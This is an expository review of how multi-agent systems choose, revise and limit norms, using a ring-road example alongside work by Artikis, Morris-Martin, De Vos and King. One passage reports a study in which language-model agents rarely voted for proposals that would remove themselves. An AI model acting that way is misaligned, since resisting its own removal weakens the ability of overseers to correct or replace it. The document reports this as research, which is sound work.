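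In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let agents form separate agreements instead of requiring a single consensus. Each agent states how far it is willing to move, and the program links agents whose positions are close enough. Linked agents then move towards one another until each group has its own agreement. The researchers tested this on data from 876 people who had evaluated six energy policies for Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. They got one, three, eight or 45 groups, depending on how much they assumed people would concede. With eight groups, becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country was one group's favourite policy and another's least favourite.

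People were generally closer to their own group's agreement than to a single consensus. Some of this gain is automatic, because people in a group of similar people have less to concede, and many of the 45 groups had only one member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could use the groups to offer different policies in different areas. But a stretch of ring road can have only one speed limit at a time, so the municipality would still have to choose between the groups there.

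No formula can make the choice of norms neutral. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that non-utilitarian rules may often work better in practice, even for people whose ideal is to add up everyone's welfare. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting who sets the limits on acceptable preferences and whether those limits suppress some groups more than others. A council could similarly publish each group's score beside the overall score.

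### What if values stay the same?

Some researchers who simulate societies explain norm change without any shift in values. In their models, the members of a group share stable values, which guide how norms arise, adapt and disappear when circumstances change or people move between groups. Suppose drivers on the ring road value clean air and develop a norm of switching off their engines in traffic jams. If newer cars stop and start their engines automatically, drivers may adapt the norm to cover only older cars. Once every car is electric, drivers abandon the norm because it no longer helps keep the air clean, though they value clean air as much as before.

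The two approaches can lead to different interpretations of the same events. The parents of children with asthma may have changed their priorities, or they may always have put their children's health first and only later learned that dirty air threatens it. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) describe a visually impaired man who prefers safety to privacy when he travels, so his agent shares pictures of his surroundings with friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, he doesn't need to give up that privacy. A program that ignored this context would wrongly record a change in his values each time the friend joined him.

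A group's average preferences can also shift without anybody changing their mind. When 500 airport taxis join the ring road, the average driver cares more about punctuality because the group now includes the taxis. If the council thinks the residents' values have changed, it may relax a norm that they still want. It should therefore record who holds each preference and in what circumstances. However, treating people's values as fixed works poorly if experience changes what they care about most.

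### When a good score misses the value

The tax model shows that a norm can score well and still be hard to defend. Under the norms tuned for fairness, the poorest group receives 2% of the common fund. That group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 members of the group have always paid their taxes. The fairness score leaves them out because it measures only where evaders end up. The equality score doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rises from 0.34 to 0.60. Many people would call a tax system fair if evaders paid what they owed, which is a different standard from making them poor.

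Choosing a formula to measure a value is a moral decision as well as a technical one. Osman (2025) notes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that economists measure income inequality alone in many ways, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, argues that people should decide which measurable goal stands for each value, so that humans stay in control. It predicts that choosing these goals will be the most controversial part of the method.

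One reply is to learn the formula from the people concerned. Osman describes a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, where doctors review patient cases and judge whether the treatment in each promotes or harms four principles of medical ethics, including patient autonomy. A program then searches for the formulas that best reproduce their judgments. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also proposes learning a value's meaning, using people's rankings of how well different options serve it. This makes the formula less arbitrary, but it still depends on whom the researchers ask, since patients may understand autonomy differently from doctors.

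The simulated behaviour is just as open to question. In the tax model, honest agents pay even when the rate is 79% of their wealth per round, and no fine deters an evader. Montes and Sierra say they fixed the behaviour only to keep the example simple, and that the method also works with agents who decide whether to comply. They expect the best norms to depend on how those agents reason, so a council would need a realistic model of its drivers before it relied on the result. Surveys may not provide one. Murukannaiah and colleagues cite evidence that answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do, and propose learning preferences from real decisions.

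Another way to avoid the problem is to choose norms without simulation. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) develops methods for choosing from a list the norms that best fit a society's values. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), each norm has a number for how strongly it supports values such as safety or free movement, and a program weighs that support against cost. This is quicker, but the difficulty becomes choosing the right numbers. If the council enters a high safety score for a speed limit that drivers ignore, the program cannot detect the mistake.

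Sierra (2025), in *Machines that now what matters*, presents the whole method as a loop in which designers inspect the Shapley values and the compatibility of the values, revise the norms, and search again. He lists how to assess the impact of a norm change as an open question. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* proposes that the agents do the search, negotiating new norms when people change the values programmed into them. The agreed norms might not be the best ones for the average of everyone's values, because they would also depend on the rules of the negotiation and each agent's power.

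## How can the agents themselves get norms changed?

Agents can negotiate new norms only if they can write them, and many are too simple for that. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget suggested in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) that ordinary agents report what went wrong and specialised agents, called synthesisers, write the new norms. Ordinary agents rarely know the history of the whole system, and requiring that knowledge would exclude simple agents. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues built a working version of this approach in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (2023).

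One method responds to the objection that earlier methods revise norms only to serve the system's goals, even when this prevents an individual agent from reaching its own. In this method, an individual agent's goal triggers the revision, and the system's goals limit what the agent can get.

### From a complaint to a new norm

An agent may ask for a norm to be changed for several reasons. Obeying the norms may lead it into a conflict, or breaking one may repeatedly be the rational choice. A norm may block a quicker way to the agent's goal, or the agent may have thought of a norm that would work better.

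Suppose an ambulance answering an emergency call accelerates to 80 km/h on the ring road, and the system records a violation. The ambulance's agent slows down and sends its synthesiser a message listing the action (driving at 80), the result (a violation), the result it expected (no violation) and the reason (an emergency call).

Each synthesiser serves its own group of agents and observes only what happens to them. It first rejects requests about problems that a change of norms cannot or should not solve, such as a flat tyre, and then handles the rest one at a time. For each, it takes a record of the state in which the agent acted, along with up to three states before it and three after. A learning program then looks for a revision that would make the agent's actions compliant without conflicting with the existing norms. If the program finds none, the norms stay as they are.

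If it finds one, the other synthesisers vote. Each works out whether one of its own agents could complete the same action under the proposed norms, and votes yes if so. The 2020 design included a discussion board where synthesisers could argue about a proposal and amend it, but the 2023 version goes straight to the vote.

A proposal with majority support goes to an agent called the Oracle, which checks it against a record of revisions it must refuse. If the proposal passes, the revised institution replaces the old one while the system keeps running, and the synthesisers tell their agents about the change. In the 2020 design, the Oracle could see the state of the whole system, and a person might have to approve its decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic. Morris-Martin and colleagues warned that this person's understanding of the system's goals might differ from the system's own.

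### Learning a rule from examples

The learning program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces readable rules instead of a table of numbers. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces it with an example about four people. The background knowledge is that Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Alice is happy, so she is a positive example. The other three are unhappy, so they are negative examples.

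The program searches for a rule that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. "Lego builders are happy" wrongly covers Bob, and "people who enjoy lego are happy" wrongly covers Claire. "Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" covers only Alice, so the program selects it. It can often learn from few examples, sometimes only one, which suits a system that has to respond to a single complaint.

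Before it can revise an existing rule, the program attaches a switch to each of the rule's conditions and adds a further condition, "and no exception applies". It can then learn to switch a condition off, or learn when an exception applies. Corapi and colleagues used this method in their work on norms.

In one of the 2023 experiments, a room violated the rule if it held more people than its maximum. Suppose a synthesiser has these two examples.

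| Room | People | Maximum | Meeting in progress | Should it count as a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| B | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |

Switching off the comparison between the number of people and the room's maximum would leave both rooms in violation. An exception for rooms with a meeting fits both examples, and the program in the experiment learned that a room is in violation if it holds more people than its maximum and no meeting is taking place there.

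If the synthesiser has only the example of room A, an exception with no conditions fits just as well. Such an exception always applies, so the rule never does, and the program deletes the rule. Sometimes that is the right answer. De Vos (2025), in *Evolving Normative Systems*, a talk on the method, works through an "early bird" rule that puts the first person to enter a room in violation. In the only example given, this violation should not have occurred, so the program deletes the rule.

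Corapi and colleagues had run into the problem of incomplete examples in a file-sharing system, where most agents had to share part of a file before downloading more. Their program's first revision of the rules satisfied the designer's examples but also created unwanted violations at every step, which the examples had not ruled out. The designer noticed this and specified that no other violations should occur, and the program then found the right rules in 23 seconds. The agent-directed method has no designer to check for such mistakes.

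The search also needs limits because there are infinitely many possible rules. Morris-Martin and colleagues mark by hand which norms the program may revise, and let it use only facts connected with the action in the request. If "meeting" were not among those facts, the program could not learn the exception.

### Four faults in a simulated building

They tested the method in a simulated building with two rooms. Eight ordinary agents tried to visit both rooms, and two synthesisers oversaw them. An agent that perceived a violation left the room, reported it and waited for an answer. In each of four experiments, the researchers put a different fault into the norms and ran the simulation eight times.

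| Fault | Correct repair | Runs with the correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room is in violation. | Delete the rule. | 6 of 8 |
| No rule records that an agent who arrives is in the room. | Add the rule. | 5 of 8 |
| A crowded room is in violation even during a meeting. | Add an exception. | 8 of 8 |
| The early-bird rule is back, and agents who enter a room wrongly keep permission to enter because of an impossible condition in another rule. | Delete the early-bird rule and the impossible condition. | 8 of 8 |

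The repairs covered all four basic edits, and 27 of the 32 runs succeeded. But eight runs per experiment are too few to rank the repairs by difficulty. The program deleted the early-bird rule in six of eight runs when that rule was the only fault, and in all eight when it also had to fix another rule. If both experiments had the same success rate, the two failures would still fall in the same experiment 47% of the time.

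### Why some repairs failed

The program can learn from an action only if the record shows the state that followed it. A synthesiser has that state only if it is responsible for both the agent that acted and the agent that acted next. In two of the early-bird runs, the program had too few examples to find a revision. In three of the missing-rule runs, the researchers had to stop some of its tasks by hand because they never finished.

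This problem could get worse in a larger system. Suppose one agent acts at a time, and the next to act is equally likely to be any of the others. With eight agents split evenly between two synthesisers, the next agent has the same synthesiser as the previous one 43% of the time. With 80 agents split evenly between ten synthesisers, this falls to 9%.

Complete records mostly led to the same revisions as partial ones but made learning considerably slower, so Morris-Martin and colleagues accepted gaps in the records. They expect a problem to recur until a complaint comes with a usable record. With a 43% chance of a usable record per complaint, three independent complaints would have an 81% chance of including at least one. But recurrence helps less when the program gets stuck. In the missing-rule experiment, three runs failed even though every agent kept running into the fault.

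Too few examples also led to overly broad revisions. In the capacity experiment, some proposals would have deleted the capacity rule. The Oracle refused them, and in every run a synthesiser eventually proposed the exception for meetings instead.

Those deletions must have passed the vote, since only proposals with majority support reach the Oracle. With two synthesisers, a single vote was enough for that majority. More voters might not have helped, because each checks only whether one of its agents could complete the action. Deleting the capacity rule passes that check, since any agent can then enter a crowded room without a violation. The ring road's synthesisers would likewise approve a limit of 90 km/h without looking at the crash figures, because every car could then drive at 80.

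The system's protection therefore depends on the Oracle's record. The Oracle accepted the deletion of the early-bird rule and refused the deletion of the capacity rule because somebody had decided in advance which deletions were acceptable. On a real road, a council could hardly list every harmful revision, and a record that banned a 90 km/h limit might still allow a limit of 85 km/h. The council would do better to have the Oracle predict lap times and crashes under each proposal, although the prediction could also be wrong. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a learning agent or a higher-order institution could maintain the record in future.

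### The case for participation

The argument for giving agents a say comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight principles for lasting institutions. Morris-Martin and colleagues rely on two, that those affected by rules should take part in changing them and that rules should suit local conditions.

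Agents that take part in changing norms can supply information that the organisation lacks. The ambulance's agent has information about why the ambulance is speeding, while the council's cameras record only another violation. An agent may also detect a problem before an outside observer can, and it can ask for a change instead of leaving the system.

But Ostrom studied people, and her principles may not carry over to programs. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested self-government with agents built on language models. Five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds, and in some runs they could write their own laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted without anyone starving in 75% of runs with self-government, compared with 52.5% without it. This evidence is weak, because the p-value was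 0.21 after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could not feed everyone, self-government made no significant difference to survival.

### Mistaken and strategic requests

In Morris-Martin and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the agents blame the norms for every violation they perceive, an approach the researchers themselves call naive. It worked in the simulation because the researchers had made sure the norms were at fault. On a real road, an agent driving a courier's car might blame the speed limit for a delay caused by roadworks, and one complaint is enough to start a revision. The synthesiser should reject such a request, but none of the four experiments measured how well it tells good complaints from bad ones. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes a milder approach, in which language-model agents review their rules from time to time and may propose no changes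 if the rules are working well.

Ajmeri and colleagues warn that if an organisation constantly adjusts its norms to its members' preferences, it risks fitting the norms to passing or idiosyncratic demands. To avoid this, a council could wait for ten similar complaints before acting, but then a resident with an unusual disability might never get a norm changed.

The simulated agents were also honest. A dishonest airport taxi might report an emergency that never happened, or 500 taxis from the same firm might send identical complaints. Agents have more reason to use such tactics if they gain from winning. In the law-making game of *NomicLaw* (2025), for example, an agent earns ten points when its proposal wins, regardless of its quality.

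Rehm found that self-interest also affects votes. In seven of the eight language models tested, agents were less willing to approve their own proposals to remove a member if that member turned out to be themselves. One model approved 85% of such proposals when the member was another agent and 3% when it was the model itself.

Delaying the harm can help a proposal pass. Rehm put different versions of one removal law to a vote. The law won 8% of votes when a preview immediately showed who would be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. The synthesisers in the 2023 system could also miss a delayed harm, because they test a proposal only in the state where the agent acted.

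### Majorities and people without a vote

Majority voting can also harm minorities. Six synthesisers out of ten could approve a change that helps their agents slightly but badly harms the other four groups. A synthesiser tests a proposal on only one of its agents, so it may overlook a minority within its own group. People with no agent in the system have no say. If the cars on the ring road proposed closing half the entry ramps, nobody would vote on behalf of the 4,000 travellers shut out.

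Ajmeri and colleagues want deliberation that is fair, transparent and hard to manipulate, but leave the procedure to future research. Giving every group a veto would protect minorities but also let any one group block a change everyone else needed. A veto limited to serious harm would be safer, if the council could define serious harm and check claims of it.

### What obedient agents leave untested

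Morris-Martin and colleagues designed the ordinary agents to obey. They say the method also works with less obedient agents and with sanctions, but the four published experiments include neither. An airport taxi driver who is happy to pay the fine has little reason to complain, so most requests might come from drivers who already obey. The council would then learn least about frequent violators.

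The simulations were small partly because larger ones make learning much slower. They also did not show whether a new norm lasts. In the 2020 design, agents hear about the new norm and each decides whether to adopt it. The norm counts as established only once enough of them comply, and if most break it, the system may have to reconsider it. Morris Martin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Towards the emergence of norms in normative multiagent systems*, presents the work on requests as groundwork for this longer process.

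By November 2025, the method had a new name, the Roundtrip Engineering Framework, which De Vos used in the abstract of a keynote at FEAR (2025), a workshop on ethical agents and robots. The talk used the same building and early-bird rule. For future work, De Vos listed self-governance and how agents come to accept norms as their own. De Vos and colleagues record that at the Dagstuhl seminar that summer she had also described early work on values, including using language models to extract them from policy documents.

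## How can limits be set on what may be changed?

The Oracle in the agent-directed method rejects any revision on a list drawn up in advance. A designer could instead decide which rules agents may change and what procedure they must follow. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) sets out such a scheme, building on two conference papers from 2009. The scheme is for open systems, where parties with conflicting goals build the agents and nobody can inspect an agent's internal workings.

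### A shared processor with changeable rules

In Artikis's example, several agents share a processor that only one can use at a time. Agents called subjects ask a chair for a turn. When the processor is free, the chair gives it to the best candidate, and a server then runs whatever the holder requests.

Artikis distinguishes power from permission. An agent has the power to do something if the system gives the act its official effect, and permission if the act brings no sanction. For instance, the chair has the power to give the free processor to the best candidate, but doesn't have permission if that candidate has already had three turns in a row. If the chair does so anyway, the candidate gets a fourth turn and the chair incurs a sanction.

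Some rules are fixed, such as the one that gives only the current holder the power to ask the server to run anything. Artikis calls the replaceable parts degrees of freedom, and the example has three.

| Degree of freedom | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Who goes next | First come, first served; random choice; requests for a particular use first; subjects without sanctions first |
| Turns one subject may have in a row | 3, 6 or 9 |
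| What the holder may run | Anything; only what it named in its request |

These settings combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sets of rules. Three of them give priority to requests for a particular use but let the holder run anything, so a subject could name the favoured use to get priority and then do something else. No agent has the power to propose those three.

The agents share the processor at level 0. At level 1 they vote on changes to the rules of level 0, and at level 2 they vote on changes to the voting rules of level 1, such as the majority needed. Level 2 is the top level, and the agents cannot amend its rules, which include the requirement for a 75% majority. A designer can add more levels, but the rules of the highest level always stay fixed.

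Further rules control how a vote begins. Any subject can propose a change if no vote at the relevant level is under way and the new rules would have certain required properties. The chair cannot propose one. Another subject has to second the proposal, which takes effect at once if nobody objects. If somebody objects, the subjects debate the proposal, and those without sanctions then vote on it.

### Measuring how far a change goes

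Artikis treats each possible set of rules as a point in a metric space, which is a collection of points with a distance between any two of them. Kaponis and Pitt (2007), in *Dynamic Specifications in Norm-Governed Open Computational Societies*, had already proposed a mathematical model of such a "specification space". The designer gives each setting a rank and chooses a formula for distance. Artikis's experiments use a weighted Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in rank, much as a walker counts blocks on a street grid:

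$$d(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,|v(x_i) - v(y_i)|$$

Here *x* is the current set of rules, *y* is the proposed set, *v* gives the rank of a setting, and *wᵢ* is the weight of degree of freedom *i*.

The other test is expected utility, *u*, meaning how well the system should perform under a set of rules. With a maximum distance *D* and a minimum utility *U*, one version of Artikis's rule is

$$permitted(y) \iff power(y) \,\wedge\, d(x,y) \le D \,\wedge\, \big(u(y) \ge U \,\vee\, u(y) > u(x)\big)$$

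An agent may propose a change only if it has the power to do so, the change is small enough, and the new rules either reach the minimum utility or improve on the current ones. If the current rules fall below the minimum, agents have a duty to propose the improvements they are permitted to propose.

Suppose the council sets three degrees of freedom for the ring road: the speed limit, the fine and the number of entry ramps closed in the evening. A change of 10 km/h, €30 or one ramp counts as one step. Utility is the share of ten-minute periods with quick laps and no hard braking. The council sets *D* at two steps and *U* at 86%. With the airport taxis on the road, a speed limit of 50 km/h and a fine of €100 give a utility of only 74%.

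Raising the fine to €160 has a distance of (160 − 100)/30 = 2. It stops the taxis from speeding and raises the success rate to 86%, so it passes both tests. Raising the speed limit to 90 km/h has a distance of 4, so it fails. A limit of 60 km/h is close enough, but it fails the utility test if the council expects it to cut the success rate to 70%, which is below both the minimum and the current rate.

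A tighter distance limit is not always safer. If *D* were 1, the fine would have to rise to €130 first. The taxis are willing to pay up to €150, so they would keep speeding, the success rate would stay at 74%, and the proposal would fail. The fine would stay at €100 unless something else improved. Artikis warns that badly chosen thresholds can leave no permitted move from most points, and recommends checking for this by computer before the system runs.

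### A forbidden proposal that passed

These tests only remove permission to make proposals that fail them, although Artikis describes them as constraining the enactment of such proposals. An agent still has the power to make a forbidden proposal, and one of his sample runs, with six subjects, shows what can happen when it does.

Two subjects are third and fourth in the queue and want the chair to choose at random instead. That change needs 75% of the votes at level 1, so one of them first proposes that level 1 should need only a simple majority. The subjects approve this at level 2 by five votes to one. The other subject then proposes random choice. It isn't permitted to, because the expected utility of random choice is below both the minimum and that of the current rules. It incurs a sanction and loses its vote, but the remaining five subjects approve the change by three votes to two, which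 would not have been enough under the old 75% rule. Soon afterwards, the chair gives the processor to the subject that was third in the queue.

Like a fine on the ring road, the sanction won't stop an agent that wants a change badly enough to accept the penalty. A council that wanted a firm limit could give agents the power to propose a change only if it passed both tests, so that a failing proposal had no effect. Artikis's framework allows such extra conditions. In the sample run, lowering the required majority made the next change possible, so the council should also protect its voting rules at least as well as the rules they govern.

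*PreSage-MS* (Carr, Artikis and Pitt, 2009) describes a platform where designers can simulate systems whose rules can change. The platform has a mechanism for moving from one set of rules to another that avoids unacceptable sets and unacceptable moves between them. Artikis's 2010 experiments use arbitrary thresholds and do not measure whether limits on change improve a system's performance.

### How ten small changes add up

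Even a firm limit on distance can let the rules move far from the original ones over many small changes, because Artikis measures distance from the current rules. He chose this to favour gradual change, but it means the permitted area moves whenever the rules do.

Suppose the ring road has 20 entry ramps, and each of the ten quieter ones is the only practical way onto the road for 400 people. After the fine rises to €160, the cars already on the road propose closing all ten quieter ramps in the evening. With less traffic the success rate would rise to 96%, but the distance is 10, so the proposal fails. The cars then propose closing one ramp, and another a month later.

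| Ramps closed | Distance from previous rules | Distance from original rules | Success rate | People shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine raised to €160) | 2 | 2 | 86% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 87% | 400 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 88% | 800 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 91% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 96% | 4,000 |

Each closure is half the size the council allows and improves the success rate. After ten closures, the road has the same rules that failed the distance test when the cars proposed them all at once.

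In any metric space, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points. If *x*₀ is the original set of rules and *xₖ* the set after *k* changes, then

$$d(x_0,x_k) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x_{i-1},x_i) \le kD$$

A limit on each change guarantees only this, and the guarantee weakens with every change. Ten changes of two steps each could move the rules 20 steps. Artikis mentions that a designer could also restrict how often the rules change. That would slow the drift and give people more time to object, but the rules could still end up in the same place.

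The utility test has a fixed minimum, so its standard does not drift, but it misses the harm because it measures only what happens to cars on the road. The result of the distance test also depends on the weights. If the council counted each closed ramp as three steps, even one closure would fail that test.

The council could also measure from a fixed reference point, such as the original rules, and require *d*(*x*₀, *y*) ≤ *R*. If *R* is 4, the third closure fails because it would be five steps from the original rules, so the drift stops with 800 people shut out. However, the higher fine used two of the four steps even though it shut nobody out. Useful changes can fail as well. If a school then opens beside the road and the council wants a speed limit of 40 km/h, it has to reopen a ramp first.

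Artikis points out that the set of rules with the highest expected utility can change with conditions such as the number of agents or the resources available. A reference point that suited the road in its first year may later exclude the rules the road needs. The council could use both limits, a small one for each change and a larger one for the total, and move the reference point only after a full review.

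### Checking rules against higher rules

Neither distance measures whether the new rules are acceptable. Legal systems often decide this by testing a law against a higher law, an arrangement known as multi-level governance. *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that runs such tests and applies it to a real case.

A 2006 European Union directive required member states to make phone and internet companies store data about people's communications, such as the time and place of a phone call, for 6 to 24 months. The UK passed regulations in 2009 to comply. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive because it breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

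The directive is a rule about rules. King and colleagues write *obl*(*a*, *d*) for an obligation to do *a* by the deadline *d*, so the directive includes

$$obl(obl(store\ metadata,\ now),\ now)$$

which obliges the state to oblige companies to store the data. The program checks whether the UK regulations contain the inner obligation. It also works out that a ban on deleting data before 12 months, together with a duty to delete it before 13, keeps storage within the directive's range.

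The Charter is harder to apply, because it requires personal data to be processed fairly but does not mention communications data. The program connects the two kinds of data with rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". Storing data about communications counts as storing personal data, which counts as processing without consent if the person has not agreed. An obligation to process data without consent counts as unfair processing, which the Charter prohibits.

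The researchers ran the program on a sequence of 17 events, most of them involving an internet user called Ada. The UK regulations complied with the directive throughout. The directive violated four of the Charter's prohibitions when the company stored Ada's data without her consent, and three when the company stored data after she had consented.

King and colleagues also proved that the program gives exactly the results their formal definitions require, but this does not show that the definitions capture the law. The program's agreement with the Court is unsurprising, because the rules that connect communications data to unfair processing came from the Court's 2014 judgment. A legislator who had used the program in 2006 would have had to guess those rules.

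A city could use the same method with a charter that prohibits unfair exclusion from public roads. Suppose closing a ramp counts as unfair exclusion if it leaves more than 500 people in total with no way onto the road. The first closure on the ring road complies, but the second violates the charter because it brings the total to 800, even though it is only one step.

In this model, higher rules do not stop a government from passing a law that breaches them, though the breach may lead to a fine or an annulment. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) describes a firmer limit, under which an unlawful change has no effect at all. Whether a change is lawful can depend on its effects. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, bars governments from making people criminals for acts that were lawful at the time. The paper's model compares the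 past under the old and new versions of the law, and rejects the change if it would make anyone a criminal retroactively. A similar condition on the ring road would stop the council from backdating a 40 km/h limit and fining drivers who drove at 48 last week.

### A list, a distance or a proof

A designer can also require proof that an important property will survive a change. Artikis, for example, used a program called the Causal Calculator to prove that no agent in his system ever has a duty to propose a change it is forbidden to propose. With only 24 sets of rules, a designer can check each one before the system starts.

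The ring road has far more possible sets of rules, about 73 million, because there are seven speed limits, ten fines and 20 ramps that can each be open or closed. A program would therefore have to check each proposal as it came in. Artikis acknowledges that such proofs take time and that the Causal Calculator can be inefficient with large systems. The check by King and colleagues is simplest when it has a complete sequence of events. If five events are unknown and each could be any of 20, there are 3.2 million sequences to consider. Their program also grows exponentially as rules about rules become more deeply nested.

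The table compares the limits on the ring road once the fine is €160. The list bans a 90 km/h limit and the closure of ten ramps at once. The proof has to show that the rules shut out no more than 500 people.

| Limit | 90 km/h | Ten ramps at once | Ten ramps, one at a time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden revisions | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Misses what nobody listed, such as 85 km/h |
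| Two steps from current rules | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Small changes add up |
| Four steps from original rules | Refused | Refused | Stops after two | Blocks useful changes too |
| Proof about access | Allowed | Refused | Stops after one | Protects only the stated property |

A list takes little work to write and is easy to understand, so it is useful for a few changes that would clearly be disastrous. Only the proof requirement blocks the closures because they shut people out. But it allows a 90 km/h limit unless somebody adds a property about crashes. Crashes depend on drivers as well as rules, so a proof about them would be only as good as the model of the drivers. The council would do best to require proof of things that the rules settle directly, such as who can get onto the road. It could use a distance limit to keep other changes small enough to test after each one.

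### When the highest rule is wrong

All these limits depend on something the agents cannot change, which may itself be wrong. In King and colleagues' case, the UK regulations passed the check against the directive, but the directive itself breached the Charter. A country that had refused to store the data would have failed the check and risked a fine. Checking against a higher rule can therefore spread that rule's mistakes to every level below it.

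Adding another level does not solve the problem, because the new level is then the highest. The top level could instead amend itself, but this can lead to paradox. For example, a legislature might retroactively repeal its own power of retroactive repeal, leaving the repeal without any legal basis. The model by King, Dignum and Jonker excludes changes that contradict themselves in this way. That makes self-amendment consistent, but it does not stop a group of agents from abolishing every limit on what they can do.

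Suppose the 500-person limit is one of the ring road's highest rules. Engineers find a crack in a bridge and need to close four ramps for repairs, but the limit forbids this because it would shut out 1,600 people.

City officials could have the authority to amend rules that the agents cannot. They could lift the limit as soon as they understood the problem, but the limit would be only as reliable as the officials, who might misjudge a case or give in to pressure from the taxi firm. The system would also have to wait for them, perhaps overnight, even if a bridge had cracked. Artikis suggests a faster option, in which designated agents temporarily allow larger changes when conditions shift substantially. The council could let an agent lift the limit for 48 hours, after which it would return unless officials confirmed the change. Somebody would still have to define an emergency, because otherwise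 the cars might declare one routinely.

Another option is to require a larger majority for amending the highest rules than for amending ordinary ones. This makes mistakes harder to correct, since under a 75% rule just over a quarter of the voters can keep a bad limit in place. It also protects only those who can vote, and a large enough group can still change the highest rules. In Artikis's sample run, five votes out of six were enough to replace a 75% requirement with a simple majority.

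Under a scheduled review, the council would have to reconsider the highest rules at fixed dates, perhaps every five years, whether or not anybody had complained. This could reveal slow changes that no single complaint would. But a wrong rule could last until the next review, and people who rely on a protection could no longer count on keeping it. If a rule lapses when the council fails to decide, its opponents only have to delay the vote. If the rule continues instead, the council can neglect the review without consequence. If the council moved the reference point to the current rules at each review, the road could move another four steps every five years, so the council should keep comparing the rules with the original ones as well.

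### Who may amend the purpose

Sometimes the purpose itself has to change. Suppose a new metro line carries most of the city's commuters, and the city wants to give the ring road over to buses and freight. That would change what the road is for and who benefits, whereas correcting an objective makes it reflect the existing purpose better. For example, a program could reasonably suggest that the council start counting the people who can get onto the road.

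Neither the agents nor their principals alone should decide whether to change the system's purpose. If the cars could change it from moving the city's people to moving the cars already on the road, closing the ramps would count as a success. An elected council has a better claim to decide, after hearing from both the people shut out and those on the road, because it answers to both groups.

The purpose can also change without any formal decision. Artikis's scheme doesn't state the purpose directly but represents it through the utility formula and the required properties, so whoever sets these largely determines what the system is for. For the shared processor, he suggests a utility based on the average wait for a turn, and he allows designated agents to calculate the expected utility of each set of rules. If those agents could also choose the formula, they could redefine success without a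 vote. The council should therefore protect the formula as one of its highest rules and vote on it separately from any norm it will be used to evaluate. Otherwise, the council could make a failing speed limit appear successful by giving crashes less weight in the formula.

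## How can an agent's value preferences be changed safely?

An elected council can decide the ring road's purpose but not what each driver values. A car's weights for safety, punctuality and clean air should match its principal's values. When those values change, the car's program has to change too, and sometimes adjusting the weights is not enough.

### Four ways for a value to change

One parent gives safety six points, punctuality two and clean air two. Her car can drive the children to school by the ring road or by a quieter road along the river. The car scores each route from 0 to 1 on each value, multiplies each score by her weight for that value and adds up the results.

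| Route | Safety | Punctuality | Clean air | Total with weights 6, 2, 2 | Total with 5, 2, 3 | Total with 3, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| River road | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

With the original weights, the car takes the ring road. If she moves one point from safety to clean air, safety still comes first, but the car switches to the river road. The strength of a preference can therefore matter even when the ranking stays the same. After the asthma diagnosis she moves three points, and the ranking changes as well.

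The program can handle both of these changes by shifting points. That isn't enough if she comes to think of clean air as what her children breathe inside the car rather than what the car emits, because the scores of 0.2 and 0.9 may then be wrong, whatever the weights. If she starts to care about quiet, the car needs a new column and a way to measure noise.

In *Design for value change* (2018), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a taxonomy of value change for technology in general. *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023), which he wrote with Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, describes five types of value change.

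| Type of change | Their example | What the car's program would need |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value for energy technology. | A new column |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Noise from wind turbines made health relevant to their design. | A new column |
| Priorities change | Car design shifted from protecting occupants towards protecting cyclists and pedestrians too. | New weights |
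| The meaning of a value changes | People once thought of privacy mainly in terms of space, and now think of it in terms of data. | A new formula for the scores |
| The specification of a value changes | The European Union outlawed battery cages, which set new requirements for animal welfare. | New requirements under the same value |

The same work recommends three design responses. An adaptable technology can itself be altered, like an app with settings that users can change. A technology that is flexible in use stays the same, but people can use it differently, like a thermostat adjusted by hand. A value-robust technology remains good enough if priorities or meanings shift, because its designers chose the option with the best average score over several sets of values.

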